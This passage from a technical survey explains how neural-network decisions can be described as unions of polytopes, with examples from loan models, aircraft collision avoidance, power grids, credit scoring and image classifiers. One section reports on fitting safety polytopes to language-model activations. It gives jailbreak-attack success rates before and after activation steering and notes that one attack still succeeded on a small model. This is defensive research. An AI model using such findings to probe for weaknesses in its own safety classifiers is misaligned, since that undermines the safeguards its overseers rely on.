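Behzadimanesh and colleagues also compare slanted and ordinary rules on measurements of iris flowers. To recognise one species, their method needed one rule with three inequalities, one of which was 0.86 × petal length − sepal width ≥ −0.5. The ordinary method needed four rules with eight inequalities, and the reader has to add up the weights of the rules that apply. Their measure counts rules, inequalities and non-zero weights, which gives 8 for the slanted version and 20 for the ordinary one. They acknowledge that this measure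 reflects how much storage a model needs, not how hard the mental arithmetic is. The lower total therefore doesn't prove that people would find the slanted version easier.

### Inequalities, corners and ranges

Woods and colleagues present their explanations as lists of inequalities. Such a list is called an H-representation, after "halfspace". A V-representation instead describes a bounded polytope by listing its corners, or vertices. Every point in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners.

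If incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, the high-income polytope of the loan model has four corners: (40, 0), (40, 15), (100, 45) and (100, 0). A bank employee can picture these corners as concrete cases. Someone who earns $40,000 can owe up to $15,000, and someone who earns $100,000 can owe up to $45,000. But checking an applicant is harder with corners than with inequalities. With an H-representation, one substitutes the applicant's figures into each inequality, whereas a V-representation requires finding weights that average the corners to those figures, which generally takes a linear program.

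The two lists can also differ greatly in length. A box with d features has 2d faces but 2ᵈ corners, so a box with 13 features needs 26 inequalities or 8,192 corners. The reverse can also happen, as with the polytope |x₁| + … + |x₁₃| ≤ 1, which has 26 corners but 8,192 faces. For the box rules and short lists of inequalities used in this field, listing corners is rarely practical beyond a handful of features.

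Giving only the range of each feature makes the rule easier to read, but it also includes people the bank would refuse. For the high-income polytope, income runs from 40 to 100 and debt from 0 to 45. Someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 40 is within both ranges, but the bank would refuse that person. The box defined by the ranges has an area of 2,700 and the polytope has an area of 1,800, so the bank would refuse applicants in a third of the box.

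The error can be far worse with more features. If 13 features are each at least 0 and add up to at most 1, each has a range of 0 to 1. The box defined by those ranges has about 6.2 billion (13!) times the volume of the polytope.

One could instead use a box that lies entirely inside the polytope. For the high-income list, the largest such box is "income at least $55,000 and debt at most $22,500". Everyone in it is approved, but it covers only 56 per cent of the polytope and leaves out Ana, who earns $50,000 and owes $18,000. Letting the range of one feature depend on the other is more accurate. Solving the slanted inequality for debt gives such a rule, "debt can be at most half of income, minus $5,000".

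### Translating regions into named conditions

Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, built a system that replaces numerical ranges with words and lets the user choose the level of detail. The user can ask when a model does something, what it does in a given situation, or under what circumstances certain inputs and outputs occur together. Fanoos then works as follows:

1. It covers the input space with boxes and computes a box that contains all the outputs each one can produce. Where the result might match the question, it splits the input box into two or three and repeats the calculation.
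2. It looks for named conditions that hold throughout each remaining box. The names come from a library that users can extend. "High", for instance, could mean at or above the 90th percentile of sample data.
3. It prefers specific names. To find them, it samples points at increasing distances outside the box and keeps the conditions that fail soonest.
4. It selects names that together describe as many of the boxes as possible. If none fits a box, it lists the numerical ranges.

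Users can then ask Fanoos for a more or less abstract answer. To make an answer more abstract, Fanoos can merge boxes or start again with larger ones. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrate this on a controller for an inverted double pendulum and on a model of processor usage.

Fanoos's formal answers are over-approximations. Asked "when do you brake?", Fanoos describes every situation in which the model might brake, and possibly some in which it never does. The model therefore never brakes outside the situations described, but it may not always brake within them. Fanoos answers questions containing the word "usually" from random samples instead, with no guarantee that the answer covers every case.

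Fanoos also searches with boxes, so it has the same difficulty with slanted boundaries as any list of ranges. However, a named condition can combine several variables. A bank could define "affordable debt" as income − 2 × debt ≥ 10, and the system could use the phrase to describe any box where the condition holds at every point. But named concepts slowed participants down in the study by Lage and colleagues. Names that the audience already uses may work better than names for unfamiliar combinations.

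### When there are a hundred polytopes

A list of a hundred polytopes may explain nothing, even if each one is easy to read. *Visualization of Decision Rules*, by Wlodyka, Mlynarski and colleagues, reports that rules derived from large medical datasets became very difficult to analyse when there were more than 20 to 50 of them. Lage and colleagues tested no more than ten lines, so their estimate of about one second per line can't be confidently extended to a hundred.

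The usual reply is that nobody has to read the whole list. To explain Ana's approval, the bank needs only one polytope that contains her. A study by Piltaver and colleagues gives this view some support. They asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees and found that difficulty depended most on how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer. This suggests that the part of a description a person has to use can matter more than its total size, although the trees in the study had at most 11 leaves.

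A reader can also sort polytopes by how many real inputs they contain. In the earlier network for boots and bags, one polytope held nearly all the training images, so the reader could start with that one and treat the rest as exceptions.

Software can also summarise a list. To find the largest debt with which anyone can get approval, it maximises debt over each polytope, using one small linear program per polytope, and takes the highest result. For the loan model, the two maxima are $45,000 and $5,000, so nobody who owes more than $45,000 gets approval. Another check requires only the signs of the weights and works for any number of polytopes. In both loan lists, every condition that involves income sets a minimum, so earning more can never turn an approval into a refusal.

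The type of approximation determines which summaries are valid. Showing that nobody above a certain debt gets approved requires a description of the approval region that is exact or an over-approximation, while showing that everyone in a certain group gets approved requires one that is exact or an under-approximation.

A solver could answer the same questions from the network itself, but each question could require a new search through the activation patterns. Once the polytopes have been computed, later questions are much easier to answer. Querying cannot provide a view of the whole model, though, because a user who doesn't suspect a strange exception is unlikely to ask about it. To get that view, the user would have to read the polytopes, and a hundred are still too many to read.

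For individual decisions, software can query the rule to answer the questions that people find hardest. In Lage and colleagues' experiments on rule length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed condition than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant wants to know what effect a change would have, and software can answer by finding the closest point in each polytope.

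## What have polytope descriptions shown about trained models?

Most published findings concern small networks that control systems such as aircraft or solar installations. These networks have few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and engineers usually know which action is right in a given situation. Engineers can therefore compare a network's decision regions with the regions they intended.

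### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS X systems advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. Their decision logic is a numeric table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes this table as too big for certified aircraft hardware. Small neural networks can compress it, but simulations test only a finite number of encounters, so they cannot guarantee how a network will behave in the others.

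Matoba and Fleuret studied a version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises on turning. Its inputs are two distances that locate the other aircraft and the angle at which it approaches. Its five answers are "clear of conflict", "weak left", "strong left", "weak right" and "strong right". They trained a network with 16 hidden units to match the system's table of advice, which it did about 96 per cent of the time. They then fixed the angle, computed the exact region of positions for each answer and drew the five regions as a map.

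Julian and Kochenderfer had drawn similar maps of their own network by evaluating it on a fine grid. Matoba and Fleuret point out an error in one of these maps, where the "weak right" region contains islands of "strong right" that do not exist in the table. A pilot could be told to turn hard right, then less hard, then hard again, even though the danger seems to be easing the whole time. The network's high overall accuracy did not reveal this problem.

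A grid revealed this error, not a polytope description, and Matoba and Fleuret report no comparable error in their own network. An exact map has the advantage of covering the space between grid points, where a grid could miss an island, but their published map covers only one angle of approach.

Exact regions can also help check whether two aircraft could come too close if the pilot follows the network's advice. Julian and Kochenderfer's method divides the input space into cells and follows every possible answer in each cell. Cells on a decision boundary have several possible answers, so the analysis includes some situations that could never arise. When Matoba and Fleuret used 40 steps per input, the network gave different answers at the corners of 5.1 per cent of the cells. With 200 steps, which makes eight million cells, the figure was still 1.0 per cent. The impossible situations can accumulate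 over an encounter of about 40 time steps. Exact regions would remove them, but Matoba and Fleuret only describe the algorithm and don't report whether the aircraft would stay safely apart.

Their network was also unusually easy to analyse. They trained it to pick the best answer directly instead of reproducing the table's numerical values, and they used left-right symmetry to halve the data. With both changes, a single layer of 24 units was over 97 per cent accurate, about the same as Julian and Kochenderfer's five layers of 25. Their exact regions therefore describe a simpler network than the one that contained the islands.

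Other work has searched this family of networks for errors. Matoba and Fleuret cite Katz and colleagues, who used their solver to show that one network does not always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) enumerates polytopes to find unsafe inputs to such a network or prove that there are none.

### Checking a share of situations

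A controller can be useful even if it makes a few mistakes, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues used PREMAP to check whether three networks choose the intended action in at least 90 per cent, by volume, of a specified box of inputs.

| Network | Situation | Intended action | Polytopes | Seconds | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Other aircraft below and descending, own aircraft climbing | Clear of conflict | 6 | 5.6 | 90.8% |
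| Cartpole | Cart right of centre and moving right, pole tilted right but swinging left | Push left | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% |
| Lunarlander | Craft left of the landing pad, moving right and falling fast | Fire main engine | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% |

All three passed, subject to the doubt about sampling error raised earlier. PREMAP stops when it reaches its target, so the 9.2 per cent that the VCAS under-approximation leaves out is not an error rate. The network may well give the right answer in much of that space.

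The location of the uncovered part matters as much as its size, because a wrong answer is more dangerous when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude than when they are thousands of feet apart. Zhang and colleagues report only its total size, but anyone with the six polytopes could check which altitudes the polytopes don't cover.

In another Cartpole test, polytopes gave more information than a yes-or-no check. The verification program α,β-CROWN proved that the network always chooses the required action when the pole's angular velocity is between −1.642 and −1.546. When the range extended to 0, the program returned "no", meaning that the network chooses another action for at least one input. PREMAP then produced two polytopes where the network always chooses the required action, and they covered 94.9 per cent of the inputs that lead to that action. An engineer could use them to see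 where the controller is reliable and where it still needs checking.

### A power-grid controller

*Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* (Logemann and Veith, 2024) examines a network that helps control voltage in a simulated power grid. The network reads the voltage at ten connection points, called buses, and adjusts a solar installation at one of them. Its two outputs set the installation's active power, which does useful work, and its reactive power, which helps regulate voltage. These outputs are continuous settings, not classes, so the polytopes are linear regions rather than decision regions.

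The trained network had only two linear regions, and almost all the simulated inputs fell into one of them. Within that region, each output, before the software rescales it, is a weighted sum of the ten voltages plus a constant. For reactive power, the largest weight is on the voltage at the installation's own bus. Logemann and Veith conclude that the controller has learned to identify its own bus, much like a standard controller that reads only the local voltage.

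The evidence for this is weak. The weight for the installation's own bus is 0.019, but two other buses have weights of 0.018. Logemann and Veith attribute one of these to the bus's position near the transformer and don't explain the other. The voltages at all the buses also rise and fall together, so very different weights could have produced almost the same settings.

The weights show more clearly how little the controller reacts to voltage. The ten weights for reactive power add up to about 0.03, so raising every voltage by 5 per cent of its nominal value increases the weighted sum by only 0.0015. In a simulation of a day and a half, the reactive setting stayed between about 0.735 and 0.743 MVar and the active setting between 1.8685 and 1.8688 MW, so fixed settings would have done almost the same thing.

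Logemann and Veith also analysed a controller for Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They drew a graph that links every pair of touching regions and shows how much the linear functions on the two sides differ. They used large differences to look for sudden changes in the car's behaviour. However, a ReLU network's output is continuous, so crossing a border between regions can abruptly change the rate at which the force on the car varies with position and speed, but not the force itself.

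### Credit models with thousands of regions

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) counts how many training points fall into each linear region. The paper's software, like OpenBox, lists only regions that contain training data. The last column of the table gives the share of regions whose points all have the same true label, including regions with only one point. For house prices, where the output is a number, it gives the share of regions with only one point.

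| Dataset | Training points | Regions | One point or one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy circles | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | about 405 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The credit network has almost as many regions as training points, so reading the exact list of regions would take nearly as long as reading the data. At most about 475 regions can contain more than one point, so over 6,900 must contain exactly one.

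Sudjianto and colleagues consider regions with only one point, or with points of only one class, a sign of overfitting and question the reliability of their linear functions. This is only partly convincing. Away from the decision boundary, we would expect a good classifier to have regions with many points of one class. The linear function in a region with one point is also not fitted to that point alone, because all the regions depend on the same network weights.

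They then grouped neighbouring regions with similar linear functions, merged small groups into larger ones nearby, and fitted a new linear model to the true labels in each group. The next table shows test results averaged over 100 runs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For squared error, lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | After merging | Groups left |
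|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |
| Two noisy circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | Squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| Simulated wave | Squared error | 0.049 | 0.072 | 10.3 |

Merging improved the results only for the credit data, and by less than the typical variation between runs. But in one example, merging left a single group, so a logistic regression replaced the network. The network's thousands of regions had given it no measurable advantage over one linear boundary.

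Sudjianto and colleagues found something similar in a network that predicts defaults on home loans from 55 features. The network had two layers of five units each, which divided the inputs into 62 regions. When applied to all the training loans, the linear function from the largest region had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.848 for the full network. Merging the regions reduced their number from 62 to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839.

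The three groups differ in ways a lender would recognise. In the largest group, which contains 85 per cent of the loans, the most important features are the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In the riskiest group, the most important feature is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. In the safest, it is whether the loan was made before or after the financial crisis began in 2007.

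These three groups describe the loans more than they describe the network, because the new models were trained on the true outcomes rather than the network's predictions. Sudjianto and colleagues report the merged models' accuracy but not how often their predictions match the network's, so we can't tell how well the groups explain its decisions.

### Errors, shortcuts and unfair rules

Polytope descriptions seem to have exposed an error, a shortcut or an unfair rule in few cases published in 2025 and 2026. Björklund and colleagues come closest, using PREMAP2 to help debug networks by highlighting important regions of the input, and to compare outcomes between groups under an assumed input distribution. They present these studies as demonstrations of the method's potential.

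Other recent work looks for shortcuts in different ways. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) trains a single-unit linear model to predict income from census data. The weight on capital gains was 23.63, above the 8.71 threshold for flagging a shortcut, and the paper concludes that standard models rely heavily on this feature. But the linear model is separate from the networks it is meant to audit, so its weights show that capital gains are an easy way to predict income, not that a particular network uses them. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) instead searches a network's internal representations for shortcuts, such as a water background that makes the network predict a waterbird.

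Forets and Schilling trained a toy network to compute x²/20 for inputs between −20 and 20, where the result is never more than 20. They then computed exactly which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105. These were −80.9 to −77.4 and 68.5 to 71.5, whereas the correct inputs are 44.7 to 45.8 and their negatives. The network fails badly outside its training range and does not preserve the symmetry of the original function. Finding this by testing random inputs would have required guessing which range to sample. The same method proved that no input makes the network output a negative number.

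Researchers developed the main ideas for fairness earlier. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses unions of polyhedra to find input regions where a network might be biased. If the analysis finds none, the network is fair by the chosen definition. Any regions it finds may be false alarms, because the basic analysis over-approximates.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) compares groups by adding up the probabilities of the polytopes in a decision region, using a separate distribution of inputs for each group. For the loan model from the first section, suppose debts in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 50, while incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in one group and between 0 and 60 in the other. The approval region contains 38 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second. The model does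 not use group membership, so the difference comes entirely from income. Whether it is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, which has to be chosen separately.

### Limits on what a region implies

A decision region describes what a model does but not how the model computes it. The earlier strip network answers "yes" when −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1, using the score 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A different network has the score

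g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and answers "yes" if g > 0. Its "yes" region is exactly the same strip. But if we delete the second hidden unit from each network, the first answers "yes" whenever x₁ − x₂ < 1, and the second whenever x₁ − x₂ > −1. The shared region could not have told us that the same change would affect them differently.

A region describes a model's predictions, not how the world works. For instance, a doctor would need medical evidence to know whether the relation between age and cholesterol in Labbaf and colleagues' heart-attack network also holds for patients.

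A region can also consist largely of inputs that never occur. The power grid's voltages move together, so most combinations of ten separately chosen voltages would never occur. Likewise, PREMAP's 90.8 per cent is a share of volume, not of real encounters. Weighting inputs by probability helps if the assumed distribution is realistic. But unusual inputs still matter, because a safety check is partly meant to cover situations that nobody has recorded yet.

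Finally, the same region can have several correct descriptions, and they can suggest different reasons for a decision. We can divide the loan model's approval region in two ways without any overlap:

- First description: the full high-income polytope, plus applicants who earn from 20 to under 40 and owe at most 5.
- Second description: the full low-debt polytope, plus applicants in the high-income polytope who owe more than 5.

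Under both descriptions, someone who earns $60,000 and owes $3,000 gets approved. In the first, the approval is explained by high income relative to debt, and in the second, by low debt. Either reason is sufficient, and the region gives no basis for calling one the real reason.

The number of polytopes also depends on the algorithm. For one set of Cartpole inputs, PREMAP produced three polytopes when it split the inputs and 106 when it split on ReLUs, with similar coverage. Comparing two models by their counts therefore makes sense only if the algorithm and the target coverage are the same, as they were in Lee and colleagues' comparison of image classes.

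## Can the method be used on image and language models?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A face of a polytope in that space is an inequality on a weighted sum of all these numbers, and nobody could say what it means. Language models have the same problem because they turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that people can't interpret individually. Most points in the embedding space also don't correspond to any text. The exact description is also far too long to compute, since even two layers of 15 units produced over a hundred million linear regions in the experiments described earlier.

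Researchers therefore usually describe regions of a model's activations, the outputs of one of its hidden layers. The layers that follow form a network too, so the derivation for ReLU networks still works with activations as the inputs. The images whose activations fall in a polytope generally don't form a polytope in pixel space, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. But anyone can test whether an image belongs to the region by running it through those layers and checking the polytope's inequalities. Each face combines features that the network has learned, although someone still has to find out what those features are.

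### Polytopes that cover many images

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern appears. The channels of the last convolutional layer make up the feature map, and the remaining layers compute the class scores from it.

Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, look for a polytope of feature maps that contains a given image and as many others of the same predicted class as possible. They call it a representative interpretation, and compute it from a few thousand reference images:

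1. Sample 50 reference images. For each one, find the linear function that gives the gap between the two highest class scores in that image's linear region. The points where this function equals zero form a hyperplane, which becomes a candidate face.
2. Start with no faces, so that the polytope contains every reference image.
3. For each candidate, count the reference images it would cut off, and divide by the number of those that the network assigns to another class. Add the candidate with the lowest ratio.
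4. Repeat step 3 until the polytope contains no more images of other classes than it would with all 50 faces.

For example, a candidate that removes 40 images of other classes and 10 of the right class has a ratio of 50/40, or 1.25. The algorithm chooses it over one that removes 60 and 30, which has a ratio of 1.5.

Both counts are submodular, which means that adding a face has diminishing returns. If a hyperplane cuts off 30 images on its own, but an earlier face has already removed ten of them, it now removes only 20. In symbols, a function f of sets is submodular if

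f(P ∪ {h}) − f(P) ≥ f(T ∪ {h}) − f(T)

whenever T contains P and h is not in T. Here f(P) is the number of images that the faces in P exclude. Finding the best set of faces is NP-hard, so the algorithm settles for the best choice at each step.

Lam and colleagues treat every candidate hyperplane as part of the network's decision boundary. This is correct only if the hyperplane passes through the linear region that produced it. Otherwise the network switches to a different linear function before the gap between the class scores reaches zero, and the class need not change at that face.

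They tested the method on four image classifiers, with 1,000 new images for each.

| Task | Polytopes | New images inside at least one | Agreement with the network on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 20 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Male or female | 20 | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Retina scans (four classes) | 40 | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Food or not | 20 | 99.7% | 98.5% |

These lists are short for such large networks, but they come with no guarantee and get up to 1.6 per cent of the covered images wrong. The tasks were also easy. The networks were 94 to 99 per cent accurate on new images, so their feature maps probably already separate the classes well. A single fitted hyperplane might have done nearly as well, but Lam and colleagues report no such comparison.

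A face that combines every number in a feature map is still unreadable, so the researchers turn each polytope into a heat map. For each face, they average the weights within each channel, use those averages to compute a weighted sum of the channels, and set negative values to zero. They then average the results over all the faces. The heat maps for one group of women highlighted the eyes and eyebrows, and those for one group of "non-food" images highlighted human bodies. When the researchers blacked out all but the most important 20 per cent of the pixels, the network's score for the class fell by only 2 to 13 per cent on average. A heat map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but it omits the thresholds, so it can't be used to check whether a new image belongs to the polytope.

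Lam and colleagues also asked 20 people with no knowledge of retinal disease to judge 50 scans after reading a short tutorial. The participants saw the network's predictions, but the researchers told them it was right 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 97 per cent. They then judged the same scans again, with heat maps and similar scans available as explanations. People who used the explanations more often improved more. But everyone took the test without explanations first, so practice may have helped, and the people who used the explanations most may have been keener and tried harder.

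### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) use polytopes for a different purpose in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They want to find a way to divide a network's internal workings into parts that people can understand. Single hidden units are often a poor choice. For example, one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

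In a network with ReLUs, making the activations larger can change what they represent, so a direction does not always have a fixed meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Similarly, the strip network from earlier, which outputs "yes" when −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1, outputs "yes" for (1, 0.5) but "no" for (3, 1.5), which lies in the same direction.

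The later layers compute a single linear function within each polytope. Crossing a face switches one unit on or off, so neighbouring polytopes usually have similar functions. Black and colleagues propose that the basic unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes. They measure how close two polytopes are by counting the units that are on in one and off in the other. They tested three predictions.

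The first was that small groups of polytopes have one meaning each. They clustered the activations of InceptionV1 and of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that most clusters had a clear theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering GPT-2's activation patterns also worked. One cluster contained "http" and "https", and another contained different terms for patients in medical trials. However, directions found with a standard statistical method also mostly had a single meaning, so this experiment doesn't favour polytopes over directions.

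They also predicted more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To test this in InceptionV1, they counted the units whose state differed between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. The result was slightly higher for images of different classes. The difference was statistically significant and grew in later layers, but it did not appear in an untrained network.

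The last prediction, that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense, was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, but scaling activations up often changed the class even where there were few boundaries. The dense zone also appeared when random noise replaced the activations from an image, so it may have little to do with meaning.

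Black and colleagues say they are not sure the gains are worth the added complexity. Clustering also doesn't break a meaning into parts. For instance, a cluster of pictures of dogs in snow would not separate "dog" from "snow".

Counting the units that switch state between two inputs doesn't require a list of regions, so it works on large networks. In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Cole (2024) used such counts on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to compare 6,200 photographs with versions altered to fool classifiers. Cole chose opposite points on spheres of widely varying sizes around each image and counted the units whose state differed between them. Cole concludes that these counts can help distinguish original images from altered ones. They could help detect attacks, but they don't explain what the network recognises in an image.

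### Polytopes or directions?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show whether they are useful for understanding a trained network. Nanda also pointed out that the case for directions does not assume that networks are linear. Each nonlinear step may turn meaningful directions into new meaningful directions, and researchers then have to work out how. Nanda had done this for a network that performs modular addition, or clock arithmetic.

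Nanda also objected that transformers, the networks behind current language models, rescale the activations to a roughly standard length whenever a layer reads them. This leaves their direction unchanged but could move them into a different polytope, so training should favour meaningful directions. Black and colleagues replied that this seemed reasonable, but that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through zero, rescaling never moves the activations across one, and each polytope is in effect a range of directions. They added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

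Nanda was also unsurprised by the clusters, because a network that gives similar inputs similar activations will produce clusters anyway. A more informative test would check whether the values along one direction with several meanings fall into separate, meaningful groups. Black and colleagues instead clustered whole lists of activations.

The comparison with an untrained network partly answers the point about random weights, because training changed where the boundaries lie. But the effect was small, and none of the experiments showed that polytopes explain anything that directions cannot.

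*From Directions to Regions* (2026) combines the two ideas. It divides a language model's activations into regions, finds a few main directions within each, and describes an activation by its region and its position inside that region. It learns these regions from the activations, so they need not match the network's own linear regions.

### Smooth units and attention

Most current language models have no exact polytopes of the kind described so far. GPT-2, for instance, uses GELU units, which bend gradually around zero instead of switching on at a point. As a result, no activation pattern corresponds to a region where the model computes a single linear function.

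Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, show how smooth units relate to ReLU. A ReLU chooses the larger of two linear functions, 0 and z. A softer version averages them, giving z a weight of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and 0 the remaining weight. The output is then

z · σ(z) + 0 · (1 − σ(z)) = z · σ(z)

The sigmoid gated linear unit, a common smooth unit, multiplies its input z by a weight σ(z). At z = 5 it outputs 4.97, almost the same as ReLU, but at z = 0.5 it outputs 0.31 instead of 0.5. The weight can be read as the probability that the unit is on, so an input near a boundary belongs partly to the regions on both sides. Replacing σ(z) with σ(cz) gives a family of units called swish, which approaches ReLU as c grows and the straight line z/2 as c shrinks to zero. GELU has the same form, with a weight based on the normal distribution.

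Black and colleagues recorded each GPT-2 unit as simply on or off, so their patterns for that model leave out these partial memberships. For a single unit the error is small. The output of z · σ(z) differs from ReLU's by at most about 0.28, and GELU's by at most about 0.17, but errors can grow from layer to layer.

Attention is a harder problem. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that come from a softmax over scores. Each score multiplies one token's activations by another's, so even if the layer copied only the token with the highest score, the boundary between choosing one token and choosing another would generally be curved. Black and colleagues list attention among their open questions.

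The last step of a typical language model can still be described exactly with polytopes. This step computes a score for each possible next token as a linear function of the final, rescaled activations, so the activations for which a given token scores highest form a convex polytope. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so each polytope can have up to 50,256 faces.

### A safety polytope in a language model

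A polytope can be fitted to a model's activations whether or not the model's units are smooth. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) fit a polytope that is meant to contain the activations of safe text. They count text as unsafe if it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities. They first pass the activations through an extra layer of 16,384 ReLUs, which they call a concept encoder, and define the polytope on that layer's outputs, so its flat faces can be bent in the space of the model's own activations.

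As before, fitting such a polytope requires deciding which inequality each unsafe example should violate. Chen and colleagues first assign each example to the inequality it violates most, then randomly reassign some so that a few inequalities don't account for all the examples. Even so, many inequalities remained almost unused.

The labels come from people who judged text safe or unsafe, so the polytope describes those judgments rather than the model's decisions. It shows that the activations contain information about safety, but not that the model uses that information. The next table gives the polytope's accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with labels for 14 kinds of harm. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary neural network of similar size that was given the same activations.

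| Language model | One face | Polytope | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

When the encoder is used, the extra faces add only one or two percentage points of accuracy. They seem to help more when each kind of harm has its own polytope. For Llama2-7B, average accuracy over the 14 kinds is 83 per cent with one face and 90 per cent with the polytope. But the polytope figures are for whichever of seven sizes scored best on the test data, and training with one face was unreliable. For animal abuse, accuracy with one face averaged 60 per cent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

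To find out what the faces mean, Chen and colleagues trained polytopes with 50 faces, without labels for the kind of harm in each example. They then measured how closely violations of each face tracked each kind. Strong links were more often isolated with the encoder than without it. In the version without it, one face was strongly linked to eight kinds of harm. The scores are relative, because the face most closely linked to each kind of harm always gets a score of 1, however weak the link is.

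They also hid certain words in examples about child abuse and measured how much each face's response changed. One face responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content, and a third to bullying and, less strongly, to violent terms. In examples about terrorism, some faces responded to several concepts. The faces are therefore partly specialised, but a label such as "the bullying face" would only summarise a few examples, while the face's inequality combines up to 16,384 numbers.

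The polytope can also be used to change what a model writes. When an activation falls outside the polytope, an algorithm moves it towards the polytope, changing it as little as possible, before the model continues. Across nine attacks designed to elicit harmful text, this reduced the average success rate from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B and from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent on Ministral-8B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The region therefore matters to the models' behaviour, but part of the reduction may come from disrupting the text, because Ministral-8B sometimes became incoherent under attack. On Qwen2-1.5B, one attack still succeeded every time.

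In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) ask how many faces such a polytope needs. They replace the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then cluster the unsafe examples and start with one face per cluster. On Qwen3.5-9B, this gave two faces for 12 of the 13 kinds of harm with reported results, and accuracies between 94.9 and 99.0 per cent.

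Two is the lowest number of clusters the method can return, because it chooses the number using a separation score that is undefined for a single cluster. The trials with random starting faces also began at two, so one face might have been enough. Uehara and colleagues had no random starts to compare with on Qwen3.5-9B, so the high accuracy there may come from the stronger language model. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, their method reduced the number of faces from 5–25 to 2–5, but average accuracy fell from 88.4 to 86.8 per cent.

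Replacing each flat face with a cone did not clearly improve accuracy. A cone marks an activation as unsafe if the activation lies within a certain angle of the cone's axis, and at 90 degrees the cone becomes an ordinary halfspace. On Qwen3.5-9B, the best cones averaged 96.7 per cent over the 13 kinds of harm, while the flat faces averaged 97.0 per cent.

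## How does it compare with other ways of explaining a model?

A union of polytopes describes which inputs the classifier assigns to a given class. Other methods explain how small changes to the input affect one score, what would reverse a single decision, or how the network computes its answer.

### One input, four explanations

The strip model from earlier computes the score f = 1 − |x₁ − x₂| for inputs between 0 and 3 and outputs "yes" if f > 0. At (1, 1.5), the score is 0.5, so the output is "yes".

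| Explanation | Result at (1, 1.5) | What the user learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | Raising x₁ or lowering x₂ raises the score | How far this holds, and where the answer changes |
| Nearest counterfactual | (0.75, 1.75) | The smallest change that gives "no" | The other edge of the strip |
| Box | both features between 0.75 and 1.75 | Every input inside gets "yes" | Four fifths of the "yes" region |
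| Polytope | −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1 | Exactly which inputs get "yes" | How the network computes the answer |

The gradient is exact only up to the line x₁ = x₂. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.5 lifts the score to its maximum of 1. The score then falls, and at x₁ = 2.5 the answer is "no", so a user who kept raising x₁ based on the original gradient would lose the "yes".

The counterfactual is the point that PICE would find. It lies on one edge of the strip, and the nearest point on the other edge is three times as far away. The box is an interval explanation. The widths of a valid box add up to at most 2, so its area is at most 1, while the strip's area is 5.

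This example suits polytopes because it has two features and a slanted boundary. For an image with 784 pixels, the polytope would be the hardest of the four to read, while the counterfactual would still be a picture. The algorithm of Woods and colleagues would return only the half of the strip where x₂ > x₁.

### LIME, SHAP and anchors

Three popular methods need only a model's outputs, so they also work on models with curved boundaries or secret weights.

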